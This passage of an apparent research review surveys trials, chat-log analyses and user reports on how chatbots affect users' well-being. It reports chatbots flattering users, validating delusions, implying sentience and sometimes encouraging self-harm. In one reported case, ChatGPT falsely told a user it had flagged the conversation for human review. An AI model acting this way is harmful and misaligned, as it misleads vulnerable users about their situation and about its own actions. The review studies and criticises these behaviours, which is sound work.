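Users' early ratings favoured the warm versions, but more than half of the advantage in engagement had disappeared by the end of the month. People tired of the warm chatbots and gradually came to like the cold ones more. A company that collected ratings only from first conversations would have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot later, and it could not have learned from any of the ratings that a month of use had no detectable effect on users' health.

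A bystander rater would have had even less information. The chatbot's setting stayed the same throughout, so much of the change was in the users. A rater might find a warm reply from the first week and one from the fourth equally friendly, even though the user was charmed at first and getting bored by the fourth week.

Kirk and colleagues are most concerned about people who liked the chatbot less as the month went on but became sadder about parting from it. They classified 23% of participants this way and regard the pattern as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a rise of about four percentage points. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

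This evidence is suggestive but not enough for a diagnosis. The classification depends on trends in a few ratings, and sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine. Other routines can have the same effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Missing a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of harm unless it comes with problems such as lost sleep or neglected friends.

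The topic of conversation did have a small effect on health. Participants liked emotional conversations more at first, but after a month, those who had them were 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those who had talked about politics. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, the politics group had improved and the emotions group had not got worse. Kirk and colleagues see this as a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

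### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. The trial included a neutral chatbot and a group without a chatbot, both of which the experiments on quarrels lacked. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. A second step removed any affirming language from the neutral version's replies. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

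After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the other two. They also found it more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends and families. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one.

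The drop in satisfaction is small and needs to be replicated. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and sycophancy detectably changed only one of the four main outcomes that the researchers had named in advance. Participants became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to people close to them. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on how well they felt other people understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how favourably they rated themselves. The group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys, so it is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

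In a separate study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Some of the difference in the earlier, shorter experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot.

The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. A careful reader of the transcripts might have noticed this, and a rater told to look for it could have marked it, but neither could have learned from any single reply that the user was becoming less content with their friends.

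Letting users choose the style would not have corrected the problem. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

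### When the text gives the wrong impression

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which users' outcomes differed slightly in the opposite direction from what a reading of the text suggested. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

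LLM judges found the most supportive behaviour in the text version, labelling 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. They also found that the text version ignored users' boundaries least often, in 3% of messages compared with 14% for the expressive voice. But among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, text users ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than users of either voice.

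The reversal is less solid than it sounds. The differences in outcomes were tiny, and the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Comparing people who spent equal time talking is also a problem, because the version they received affected how long they talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice. Controlling for something the treatment changes can create or hide differences. Even so, the supportive language the judges counted was not associated with better outcomes.

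The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have talked to it longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the fall just as well.

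Transcripts sometimes contain information that users overlook. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers, some of whom also worked on the manipulation study, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered previous conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. Participants reported similar levels of self-disclosure in all three groups, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster with the version that had a memory. A privacy reviewer with the logs would have noticed a possible risk that users did not report. The finding is exploratory, and sharing more details does not necessarily mean sharing more sensitive ones.

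Most of the other comparisons between these versions found no difference. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or more likely to regret what they had shared. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went on. Participants whose chatbot had a memory or no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had a profile of them did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The trial lasted only five days and had no follow-up, so these changes may have been brief.

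Harms that have nothing to do with what the chatbot wrote are the hardest to detect from transcripts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and remained so two weeks after returning to AI. During the break they also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

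Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI most often for productivity, not companionship. Some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the chatbot. A rater who reads a chatbot's reply to a request to fix a spreadsheet will correctly find nothing wrong with it, and the user will probably be pleased with it. Any loss would come from not having talked to a colleague instead. In Knox and colleagues' terms, this is harm compared with having no chatbot, which nobody can find by comparing one reply with a better one.

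The effect on loneliness was small and only moderately certain. Participants knew they were giving something up, which may have led them to make plans or to expect to feel better. Loneliness is also only part of the overall effect, since a person who saves an hour by using a chatbot may have gained more than they lost.

### Chatbots built to improve well-being

Some trials find benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot discusses users' moods and suggests activities such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use it at least two days a week for six weeks or to go without it.

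By the end, the students with the app reported about a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion than the others. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. Their depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change, which is perhaps unsurprising since they were not selected for having these problems.

In this trial, the students' approval of the app was consistent with their outcomes. When the researchers asked what using the app was like, 58% of the students who answered mentioned, unprompted, some improvement in their general well-being. But the students also reported the outcomes themselves, so both measures would rise if they liked the app and wanted to be positive about it. The comparison group received nothing, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from those of the app's other activities, its reminders or the expectation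 of feeling better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

A chatbot designed as therapy has helped people with more serious symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which symptoms fell more among the chatbot's users than among people on a waiting list.

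The results may differ partly because Flourish encourages users to contact other people, which the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial was not meant to do. The choice of comparison could also explain much of the difference. Cachia and colleagues compared an app with no app, while Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues could therefore have found no difference even if both chatbots had helped users somewhat.

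### What these trials can't detect

Researchers have a duty to protect participants, so they remove many of the dangers they would need to study. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful messages and told people to treat the advice with caution. In a pilot for the personalisation trial, the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in conversations, and the team rewrote its instructions before the main trial. Flourish scans for signs of a crisis and directs users to help. These precautions were right, but they mean a reassuring result applies to a supervised chatbot used by people who were mostly well.

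Use was also modest. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. None of these studies included anyone who talked to a companion for hours each night. Four weeks may also be too short for some harms to develop.

Nearly all the outcomes come from questionnaires. People may say that they followed advice when they only meant to, or may not notice that they have become more withdrawn. Kirk and colleagues added one test of behaviour, in which participants had the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did so, and the odds of doing so were about twice those after a single conversation. This test measures attachment rather than health. No trial collected reports from friends or relatives on how the participant was doing.

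Rare harms are a problem of numbers. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people would suffer a psychiatric crisis during the trial without a chatbot, and that using one doubles this to 2 in 1,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

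where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 is the value that corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 the value that corresponds to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the sum in square brackets is 0.002995. Dividing by 0.001² gives 2,995, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. That is about 20 times the number of people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

The requirement rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer:

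| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with the chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

A trial that finds no cases of serious harm is only slightly reassuring. If none of 2,302 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770. At that rate, a trial of this size would find no cases 5% of the time, and a product with 100 million users could seriously harm about 130,000 people.

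Even a trial with 23,500 people in each group could miss the effect if the people who had crises dropped out. Researchers would expect about 23 crises in one group and 47 in the other. If 5% of participants failed to return, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, more than 1,100 people would be missing from each group, and someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to fill in a follow-up survey. The researchers would need hospital records, or a relative they could phone, to find out what had happened to the missing participants.

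## Ratings, chat logs and reports from real use

A trial able to detect rare harms would need tens of thousands of people, but chatbot companies already store far more conversations than that. Some users have also rated the chatbot, given researchers their chat logs or described how things turned out. These sources include people in the kind of danger that researchers wouldn't allow in a trial. But nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot or go without one, so researchers can't establish what would have happened otherwise.

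### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

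In one example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them to put the economy ahead of the environment when they don't really see it that way. It could also distort their actions by drafting a public comment that doesn't match their position.

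It is rarely clear from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation created the potential for distortion. They counted harm as actualised only if the chat contained a sign of it. For actions and value judgments, the sign was typically regret or resentment, as when users wrote that they should have followed their own intuition. For beliefs, the sign was a user adopting a false belief or acting on one, for example by ending a relationship.

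One Claude model screened out plainly technical conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The grades were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

The table gives the main results. The rates for severe potential come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study. The ratings in the last two rows come from a separate sample.

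| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actualised harm | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Thumbs-up rate, actualised harm | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

Actualised cases can outnumber severe ones because the researchers also looked for them in conversations with moderate potential.

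For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Anthropic writes that the chatbot's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, but the study did not measure how often it helped.

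Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by emphatically endorsing what they already thought, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. Most users in these conversations asked for this kind of confirmation. Claude seldom invented facts. Mara's conversation would probably count as mild or moderate, since she asked whether to cut off her brother and then sent the message the chatbot had written.

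If Mara regretted the message a month later, she would probably say so in a new conversation, or not tell the chatbot at all. The researchers analysed each conversation in isolation, so they would miss her regret. They therefore regard their figures for actualised harm as a likely lower bound. But mistakes by the LLM judge could make the figures too high. The rate for beliefs corresponds to about 720 conversations, and a false alarm in 1 conversation in 5,000 would account for 300 of them.

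Signs of harm were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to the chatbot, dependent on it or unusually deferential. About 1 conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The same model used the same transcript to rate both the user's state and the potential for harm, so a halo effect could explain part of the link.

### Do users approve until they notice?

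The ratings come from 563,612 interactions that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, whichever kind of distortion was involved. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that this pattern reversed when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's output. A possible but unproven explanation is that people approve of harmful conversations until they notice the harm.

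These ratings are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, sorted partly by what users had written in them. They did not observe anyone changing their mind about a conversation. Regret is one of the main signs of actualised action or value distortion, and people who have just told a chatbot that it misled them are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also explain the low ratings this way.

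The ratings for distorted beliefs have the opposite problem. The signs in that category include users thanking Claude or telling it that it had opened their eyes, and most of these users still held the belief, so they would naturally give high ratings. The result still matters for any company that searches its thumbs-down ratings for harm, because the company would find people who regret sending a message but miss many who have adopted a false belief. In the main sample, the researchers detected such beliefs 2.7 times as often as regretted actions.

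The above-average ratings for potential harm are less circular, because the researchers' definition of potential harm doesn't include regret. But timing may explain some of the difference. Both thumbs-up ratings and potentially harmful conversations became more common during the period. The average monthly thumbs-up rate was about 77% up to April 2025 and 83% from May to October. If potential harm had no effect on users' ratings but was twice as common from May onwards, potentially harmful conversations would still have a thumbs-up rate of 80.7%, about one percentage point above average, because more of them came from the later months. Sharma and colleagues found higher ratings for potentially harmful conversations in every subject area but describe no similar check by month.

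Ratings from real use also don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. When a chatbot gives a verdict, the user may have asked for it, and relying on advice isn't always harmful.

The rated sample also ends before the main one begins, and it contains only conversations that users chose to rate. In August 2025, about 1% of rated interactions had signs of actualised belief distortion, roughly 20 times the rate in the main sample. The researchers found no actualised value distortion in the main sample, but they must have found some in the rated sample, because they reported how users rated it. Delighted and angry users may both be more likely to rate a conversation, so the ratings can't show how the much larger number of users who rate nothing would have judged theirs.

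A better test would have the same people rate a conversation on the day it takes place and again a month later. The paper also tests whether reward models score potentially harmful replies higher.

### What users report and what their families report

People who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them can report it to the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these reports. Affected users wrote 95, and close observers, mostly relatives and partners, wrote the other 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience recorded what each report mentioned.

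| Mentioned in the report | Affected users | Close observers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot validated the user's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
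| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Close observers more often described how the person had changed, while users more often described what the chatbot had written. The two rows about heavy use illustrate the difference. Intensive use meant chatting for most of the day, or repeatedly chatting overnight or for at least eight hours, which a partner can see. Compulsive use meant losing control over the chatting, which the user may feel long before anyone else notices.

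People who have lost insight no longer recognise that something is wrong, so they are unlikely to fill in a form about harm. The users who did so had probably begun to doubt the chatbot. Eight of them described a recovery, which no close observer did. Close observers were more likely to describe ongoing symptoms, in 24 reports compared with six from users. A company that relied on users' complaints would therefore hear mostly from people who were already recovering.

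Some of the differences may come from the questionnaire. The form for close observers included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had said the AI was conscious. It had no direct question about loss of insight, so that difference is harder to explain this way. The close observers may also have been describing more severe or more conspicuous cases. The similar rates of hospital admission count against this, but four close observers reported a death by suicide, an outcome that affected users could not report about themselves. The two sets of reports are not linked, so they can't show whether a user and a relative would describe the same events differently.

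The raters worked from short, unverified accounts and agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (a kappa of 0.52). The reports also can't show how common such harm is, because everyone who wrote one wanted to report harm, and ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, most of whom have never heard of the support group.

People close to a user are also limited to what the user lets them see. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who later died by suicide, told ChatGPT that his brother was "friends with what I show him", according to transcripts quoted by PolitiFact. He added that the chatbot knew more about him than his brother did. If surveyed at that time, his family might have reported little to worry about.

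### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Researchers can partly fill this gap if users or their families hand over the chats. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 people, many of them reached through the same support group. One user came to believe they could travel faster than light. Another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and a third died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

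The team read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used a Gemini model to search all 391,562 messages for these behaviours. The model detected some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient.

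A bystander rater who read a whole log would be unlikely to miss this. But the researchers had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, and they excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so it is unclear how often the same wording appears in conversations that end well. They also count summarising what the user has just written as sycophancy. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and good therapists do it too. Moore and colleagues warn that their list describes these 19 cases and can't distinguish a delusional conversation from a normal one.

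The LLM judge also raised many false alarms. In a test sample, a majority of human raters agreed with 164 of its 250 marks. Because violent and suicidal messages are sensitive, two researchers checked every one it found. They kept 82 of 133 messages about violence and 69 of 81 about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. An outside reader can recognise a reply that encourages self-harm as dangerous without knowing what happened next.

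After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already going to talk for hours may have been more likely to become romantic. Three of the 19 people account for 57% of the messages, so figures calculated across all messages partly reflect those three people's habits.

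The logs contain little about the users' lives outside the chat, and no diagnoses or measured health outcomes. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had been through such episodes. Moore and colleagues report that many of the people in their study took part, and that the interviews corroborated the logs. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Patients don't have to contact a support group to appear in case notes, but a psychiatrist can record chatbot use only if somebody mentions it.

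### Three weeks in which the user did not notice

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him through a conversation of more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and that the episode lasted about three weeks. He gave up the belief with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Afterwards he felt betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

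Brooks gave his transcripts to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes Brooks's attempts to report the problem. ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and another suggested pressing thumbs-down on incorrect or problematic responses.

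That advice only works if the user notices the problem. If someone had asked Brooks for a rating in the second week, he would presumably have praised the chatbot, because it was telling him he was a genius. He was ready to press thumbs-down only after he had been harmed.

Automated classifiers might have detected the problem sooner. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released a set of them for studying emotional well-being in chats two months before the episode. Adler later applied some of these to 200 messages from Brooks's conversations. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to detect this but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved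 an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Adler already knew the outcome when he ran the classifiers, and the published results don't include how often they flag harmless conversations. That rate matters a great deal when a harm is rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 belongs to a spiral like this one, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would make 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones in a million conversations. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Repeated flags for the same user over several days would be much stronger evidence than a single flag.

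Adler was also partly swayed, even though he was outside the conversation. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT could not report itself, but its claims were so insistent that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability.

### Users who notice flattery and users who want it

Many people notice sycophancy without first going through a crisis. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Some users had become suspicious because the chatbot praised every question before answering it. Others tested it by proposing a bad business idea, pretending to be somebody else or putting the same question to a rival model. One noticed that it reversed its answers on subjects from dentistry to cars depending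 on how the question was worded.

Several of these tests require effort or prior knowledge. A user who knows that a business plan is bad can see that the praise is empty, but Mara has no equally clear way to check what the chatbot tells her about her family. One Reddit user was convinced that a project would succeed, abandoned it after realising that the chatbot flattered everyone, and no longer knew what to believe. Users who never notice the flattery don't post about it, so the forum posts can't show what share of users are fooled. Most students in the debugging experiment did not notice it.

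Others on the forum value the same behaviour. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. They counted keywords and emotional words, which can easily misclassify sarcasm, so the similar percentages mean little. The posts are more informative. Some users credited the chatbot's validation with helping them recognise abuse, get through a mental-health crisis or calm an autistic meltdown.

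Two commenters disagreed about an article on a divorcing woman who had found ChatGPT helpful as a therapist. The first worried that it had only flattered her and never challenged her. The second replied that outsiders can't know her inner experience, and that the validation had obviously improved her life. But the second commenter was also an outsider, and had no better evidence of the woman's outcome than the first.

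### Companion users and their doubters

Users of companion apps often meet this kind of doubt. Participants in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) said they could tell the AI things that other people would judge them for. One who had had bad experiences with dating felt safe with a companion that would not cause harm. Another had lost their father, the only person who had understood them, and found some of that attention again in the chatbot. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), some users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika reported better social skills and stronger offline relationships.

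A rater who knew nothing of the grief or the bad relationships might mark the attachment as harmful. But these reports don't establish a lasting benefit either. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people liked the warm ones more but ended up no healthier on average, though some may have benefited.

Enthusiasts can also recognise risks. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described the chatbot as a mirror that could produce "AI-guided delusions" in people who don't watch their own use. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, a user described a model that suddenly started pushing for flirtation and sex.

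Outsiders' hostility affects what researchers can learn from public posts. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that people who discuss apparent signs of consciousness in their companions are told on Reddit that they are mentally ill, and that its participants tended to prefer private or invitation-only forums for fear of harassment. Public posts may therefore leave out many committed users, both those doing well and those who most need help. Users who do post publicly but expect ridicule also have a reason to play down their doubts.

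Some users also hide the relationship from their friends. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults, lied about their AI use to their many artist friends, who opposed AI. Another participant had ended a relationship with a companion and partly wished it had never happened. Friends could help check whether someone's offline relationships have improved or suffered, but those who don't know about the companion can't connect it to any change they see.

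## Tests that show the evaluator a vulnerable user's circumstances

Researchers can supply the facts that a transcript leaves out by writing a profile of an invented user, covering age, health, debts and friends. An evaluator then scores the same reply twice, once without the profile (context-blind evaluation) and once with it (context-aware evaluation).

### The same answer for different people

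In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) showed the evaluator vulnerable users' circumstances when testing chatbot advice on health and money. The study also appeared as a conference paper, *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. The researchers used language models to remove the personal details from 2,700 Reddit posts and turn them into plain questions, such as how to decide whether to pay off debt or invest. They kept 48 questions and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

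People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile covered 14 facts, including income, savings, disabilities and social network. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, estimated how likely each answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how well the answer's warnings would protect the user. It combined these estimates into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table gives averages across the three chatbots.

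| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Financial advice | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and a score of 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The judge scored the same answers about two points lower when shown the circumstances of highly vulnerable users. For users with few problems, the score given without that context was, if anything, too low.

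One of the highly vulnerable clients is Aisha, a 17-year-old in Detroit who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. She has one close friend, and what she sees online makes her feel worse about her body. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot recommends eating a bit less, moving more, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. It ends by advising people with certain conditions, including a history of disordered eating, to check with a healthcare professional.

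The judge gave this answer a 5 without the profile and a much lower score with it. Kempermann and colleagues explain that weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia, and that the answer's warning comes only after detailed instructions. A crowdworker picturing an average adult would have had no reason to object.

The paper's other case is less convincing. James, a single father, earns $18,000 a year from gig work, has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The chatbot suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging, because his debt costs more than 20% a year and savings earn about 4%. But on $3,500, the difference is roughly $47 a month, and the chatbot's next step includes paying off high-interest debt, though it mentions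 an emergency fund first. The researchers also worry that unfamiliar financial products would confuse James into doing nothing, which is possible but untested. An evaluator who knows that a user is poor may judge an answer harmful when it would have served him reasonably well.

The study's main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts or give the advice to real users. They showed that the judge's scores change when it has a user's profile, but they could not show that the new scores more accurately reflect what would happen to Aisha or James.

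Part of the change may also have come from the instructions, which allowed the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. If the judge always did so, this would explain about half of the two-point fall and all of the rise. The results for medium vulnerability are easier to interpret because the instructions allowed no such adjustment for that group. Its scores still fell by 0.8 points for health but only 0.2 for finance. Context therefore probably matters, but the published gap may overstate how much. The researchers had also asked for questions whose safest answer depends heavily on personal circumstances, so the gap would presumably be smaller for everyday questions.

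### When users say more about themselves

A real Aisha might mention her anorexia, which could change the chatbot's answer. To see how much this would help, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, collected new answers and had the judge score them. To choose the facts, they used two rankings for each theme, such as debt or diet. Ten professionals ranked the facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The two rankings shared most of their top five facts, and the choice of ranking made no detectable difference.

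Including the five most relevant facts about the user in the question reduced the gap between context-blind and context-aware scores for highly vulnerable users from about 1.8 points to 0.8 for financial advice. For health advice, Claude's gap fell from 2.2 to 1.4, and Gemini's results were similar. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the judge could still take off a point for high vulnerability, which could account for all of the gap in finance and most of it in health.

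Real users may also disclose less than they predict in a survey. Someone with an eating disorder who wants to lose weight might rank "health status" highly but has a reason not to mention the disorder to a chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, participants left out relevant information even though the symptoms were invented and they had nothing to hide.

The professionals also did not always agree on which facts belong in a profile. Agreement between their rankings was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking, gambling and similar habits, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts could therefore write quite different profiles of the same heavy drinker, and the judge might score the same answer differently for each profile.

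*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) introduces a test that gives the chatbot a harmless-looking question and picture but shows the user's profile only to the evaluator. To do well, the chatbot has to recognise that the missing background could make its advice unsafe. In Aisha's case, it could have asked about any history of eating problems before giving a plan.

### Simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities

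Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested whole conversations, with an LLM playing the user. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns. An LLM judge scored the chatbot's behaviour in all 810 conversations from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

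Scores were highest for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users without a vulnerability elicited less concerning behaviour than those with one. What the user wanted also affected how concerning the conversations were. Those with obsessive-compulsive users were mostly low in risk, but became more concerning when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

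Weilnhammer and colleagues think ordinary supportive behaviour does harm when it worsens the user's particular problem. Agreement can strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis, and warmth can deepen the dependence of someone who fears abandonment. If so, a bystander rater who looks for unkind or reckless replies might overlook both harms.

The first experiment in *Safe for Whom?* kept the answer the same and changed only the user's profile, so it could isolate the effect of a user's vulnerability more neatly than the simulation scores can. In the simulations, the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and the judge's view of them all varied together. The high scores for psychosis may mean that chatbots handle psychosis badly, or that the judge rates similar replies more harshly when the user seems psychotic.

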